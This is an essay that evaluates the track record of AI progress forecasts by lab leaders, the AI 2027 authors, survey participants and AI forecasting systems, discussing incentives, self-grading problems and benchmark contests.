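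Insiders also disagree with one another. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects dozens of forecasts made that year. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI within three years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs his own AI company, expected AI that can learn as well as a person in five to twenty years. They weren't forecasting quite the same thing, but we would expect a narrower range if inside knowledge were enough to predict when such AI will arrive.

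### Why they might predict fast progress anyway

Companies that say human-level AI is close find it easier to raise money, and many of their employees own shares. There is social pressure too, since a researcher whose colleagues all expect AGI within five years would have to keep defending a forecast of 2060 but not one of 2030. People who expected fast progress were probably also more likely to join such a company.

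The incentives are a reason to give these forecasts less weight, but they don't show that the forecasts are wrong, and we can't work out from them how much less weight to give. A salesman might say "three years", but so might an honest forecaster with excellent information. 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will be slower than the leaders expect, though perhaps by only a few years.

Insiders can also be sincerely mistaken about their own work. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed. METR, the group that measures time horizons, had earlier run a randomized trial in which open-source developers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use AI tools. The trial used tools from early 2025 and a different kind of programmer, so both results could be right. But it also cast doubt on developers' own estimates of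 how much AI helps them, and the Anthropic figure is such an estimate.

### Laboratory leaders' predictions

The first four predictions in this table come from Taylor's collection.

| Who | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." | End of 2025 | Mostly false, in Taylor's judgement |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." | September 2025 | False "in the relevant sense", in Taylor's judgement |
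| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic, 2025 | Models will work autonomously for "full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Depends on how often they must succeed |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, 2025 | AI will write most of the code for Meta's own coding-agent projects | 12 to 18 months later | Only Meta can easily check |
| OpenAI | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |

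Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Taylor rejects the number of lines as a measure, presumably because a programmer can accept thousands of lines from an AI system and still do most of the difficult work. Someone who counted lines at a company that uses AI heavily might have given Amodei a better grade.

Schrittwieser's prediction has a similar gap, since it doesn't specify how often a model must succeed. In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Mythos an 80% time horizon of about three hours, well short of a working day. If succeeding half the time is enough, the prediction came true, because METR had already measured horizons longer than eight hours at that success rate.

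The most accurate predictions were about what a company would achieve by its own efforts. This is unsurprising, because a company can move staff and computing power towards a target it has announced. OpenAI chose the goal of building a research intern, decided what would count as one, and then measured the result. Its success is some evidence that OpenAI knows what it can build in a year or so, but weaker evidence that it can predict the progress of the field as a whole.

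Musk's record is worse than a single missed forecast. In 2025 he said digital superintelligence might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure". Charles Platt complained about this kind of moving deadline in the 1990s, but Musk's is only twelve months away. Other companies word their forecasts so that they are difficult to get wrong. OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and it's hard to imagine what would have counted as a failure.

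Taylor graded six predictions that people made in 2025 about that year. The only correct one came from Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI companies, who said that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Taylor warns that the sample is biased, because people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Earlier predictions erred in both directions. In 2023, Taylor herself predicted that AI would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle in 2025, and she marked that false because she had underestimated progress.

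### The people who wrote AI 2027

Full-time AI forecasters combine knowledge of the subject with practice at forecasting. The best known wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over coding at a leading company and superintelligence follows before the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, according to the AI Futures Project, to which both men belong.

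In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each number, it divided the actual speed of change by the predicted speed, so that 1 means exactly on schedule. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
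| An AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the group concluded that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario puts the takeoff about 1.7 to 2.7 years after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would come after 2.6 to 4.2 years, between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group's model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

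The scenario described faster progress than its authors expected by the time they published it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By April 2025, the group's rough median for a superhuman coder was 2028. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace is therefore a bigger miss for the scenario than for the forecasters, whose medians were already somewhat later.

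Their medians got later during 2025. By the time of the grading, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s. During 2026 both moved their dates earlier. Good forecasters change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, and a change of a year or two is small compared with the 13-year shift in AI Impacts' survey date between 2022 and 2023. Still, anyone who read a single headline about "the AI 2027 forecast" would have seen a different date depending on the month.

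### Why grading yourself is weak evidence

The group arrived at 65% by averaging its results first within categories, such as revenue and computing power, and then across them. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The group preferred the first method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative. That choice is reasonable and doesn't seem self-serving, since it made the group look worse, but the other figures are just as easy to defend.

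A second problem came from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software research. The AI Futures Project explained that it had set its estimate for early 2025 too high because METR's trial hadn't come out yet. Suppose it had predicted a rise from 1.3 to 1.5 in a year, then decided that the true figures were 1.1 at the start and 1.3 at the end. Uplift would have risen by 0.2, as predicted, but measured against the original starting estimate it wouldn't have risen at all. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors said that a change of this kind was the main reason uplift had scored only 17%, and that he hadn't been sure how best to handle it.

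The group also found an error in a graph it had published with the scenario. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model that was supposed to have produced the graph. The forecast therefore looks much too fast or almost exactly right, depending on which curve is used.

Later in 2026 the authors graded themselves again and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, with 75% as their working figure. Part of the change may reflect faster progress, but the two percentages also cover different sets of predictions. The authors had removed some older ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had been one of their worst misses. They had also removed the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on schedule, so the net effect of the removals isn't obvious.

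Graders have even more freedom with qualitative predictions. The authors judged most of theirs to be on pace, including a passage about AI agents that are impressive in theory and unreliable in practice. They admitted that another passage, on how companies train their models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. One reader gave a B or B-minus to the prediction that companies would update models "frequently", since the authors never specified how often that meant.

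Friends can also grade forecasts generously. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, said of Kokotajlo's 2021 post about the years to 2026, "He got it all right." *Introducing AI 2027* then lists several misses. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, the US restricted chip exports to China about two years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and a wave of AI propaganda never really came. The post was still unusually good, but Kokotajlo became famous partly for that reason, and we don't know how many similar posts from 2021 turned out badly and were forgotten.

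The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, recorded two hits, three misses and five "partials" for the ten predictions it made in 2025. Its success rate is 20% if partials count as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

These groups deserve credit for writing predictions down and returning to them, which most AI researchers never do. But the grades lack a comparison. If an economist and a well-read amateur had forecast the same revenue and benchmark scores in April 2025, we could tell whether full-time forecasters improve on simply extrapolating from past data.

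### Interested laypeople and the AI Digest surveys

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in computer security and machine learning, ran one of two projects that have collected forecasts from people who follow AI closely. He asked readers of his website for predictions about AI, then reviewed the predictions in 2025 and found that the readers had been overconfident. They chose to take part, and many probably work with computers, so they fall between laypeople and experts.

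The larger project is the survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. Its forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly accurate. Epoch AI reports that the 421 participants came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Of these, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, though four in five of that group had five years or less. Half of all participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did.

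About 114 participants had no experience in AI, which would be enough for a useful comparison with the other 307, but Epoch AI's analysis doesn't include one. It compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). This fits the XPT result that short-run accuracy had little relation to long-run views, so we can't use even a good benchmark record to decide whose date for human-level AI to believe.

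Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, averaging 81%, so as a group these people were well calibrated. Only about a third of participants gave valid ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

They did worse on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% ranges included the actual figure. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. Company staff know this sort of thing and outsiders don't, but tripling the correct figure over a year would still have given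 a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

They erred in the other direction on public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. These forecasters, who think about AI every day, seem to have overestimated how much other people think about it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the 2026 survey, which again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and adds uplift.

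### Machines that forecast

A layperson can now also ask a machine for a forecast. Most of the best forecasting systems are built around large language models. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards what is old or irrelevant, and has several models produce forecasts. Another model then weighs their reasoning and gives a final probability.

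In July 2026 this system led the tournament table of ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for its comparison with superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal skill but don't prove it, because a test with too few questions can also miss a real difference.

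The superforecasters' forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. FRI uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer machine forecasts, and says this method becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment has a stake in the result, but its description of the test is correct. FRI plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

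Good Judgment also suspects the machines of copying market prices. On some questions, ForecastBench shows each system the current price on a prediction market, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench (84%) scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

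Metaculus runs a more recent contest, in which paid human forecasters called Pros answer the same questions as the machines, and the machines can't see the Pros' answers. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team's score on a yes/no question that resolves "yes" is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other team's. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best machines averaged −20.03 against the Pros, which means roughly that where the Pros gave the actual outcome 50%, the machines gave it 41%. In spring 2026 the machines averaged −1.25, which corresponds to 49.4%. In summer they averaged −0.26, and Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this gap was far from statistically significant.

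The machines had caught up faster than expected. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its Pros by mid-2027. When humans and machines are ranked individually, Pros still take the top four places, but they now hold six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that machines couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks they are close. He works with a company that makes a forecasting machine.

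This is a large practical change for laypeople. Astral Codex Ten points out that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best forecasting machines in the spring contest. Someone with no training in economics can now get a forecast of next quarter's inflation about as good as a professional's, and there is no obvious reason why they couldn't do the same for next year's AI benchmark scores.

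### Why this doesn't validate a date for human-level AI

All the questions in Metaculus's spring contest resolved between January and May 2026. AI was one of 17 subjects, and the other questions included ones on petrol prices, Tesla deliveries and the temperature in March. A machine can therefore do very well in the contest and still be poor at forecasting AI.

The usual forecasting method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little may work worse for AI than reasoning from one big idea, such as that larger models keep getting better. If so, Tetlock's hedgehogs may have an advantage over his foxes in this field. The prompt Metaculus gave its own machines says that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time." That is sound advice for petrol prices, but not for something like the MATH benchmark. Astral Codex Ten calls AI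 a forecasting anomaly because the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated its progress year after year.

Some researchers don't think there is an anomaly. Even well-calibrated forecasters sometimes miss, and because most AI abilities improve together, the dozens of misses from 2022 to 2026 may all come from one piece of bad luck. Both explanations fit the record so far, and a few years of slower or faster progress would help to tell them apart.

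Copying would be a particular problem for long-range questions. If a machine gets much of its accuracy from market prices and other people's forecasts, its date for human-level AI may just be the Metaculus crowd's date, stated more confidently. Users can't easily correct this by asking for a different point of view. Researchers at FRI told Astral Codex Ten that a machine told to assume fast AI progress raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow.

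People have trouble forecasting the distant future too. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argued that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions about AI. Machines offer a new way to study the problem, because researchers could in principle remove everything a system knows about recent decades, ask it to forecast them, and score the answers immediately instead of waiting fifty years. Astral Codex Ten calls this the dream experiment. It would show whether machines can forecast decades ahead in general, but human-level AI did not arrive in any of the decades available for testing.
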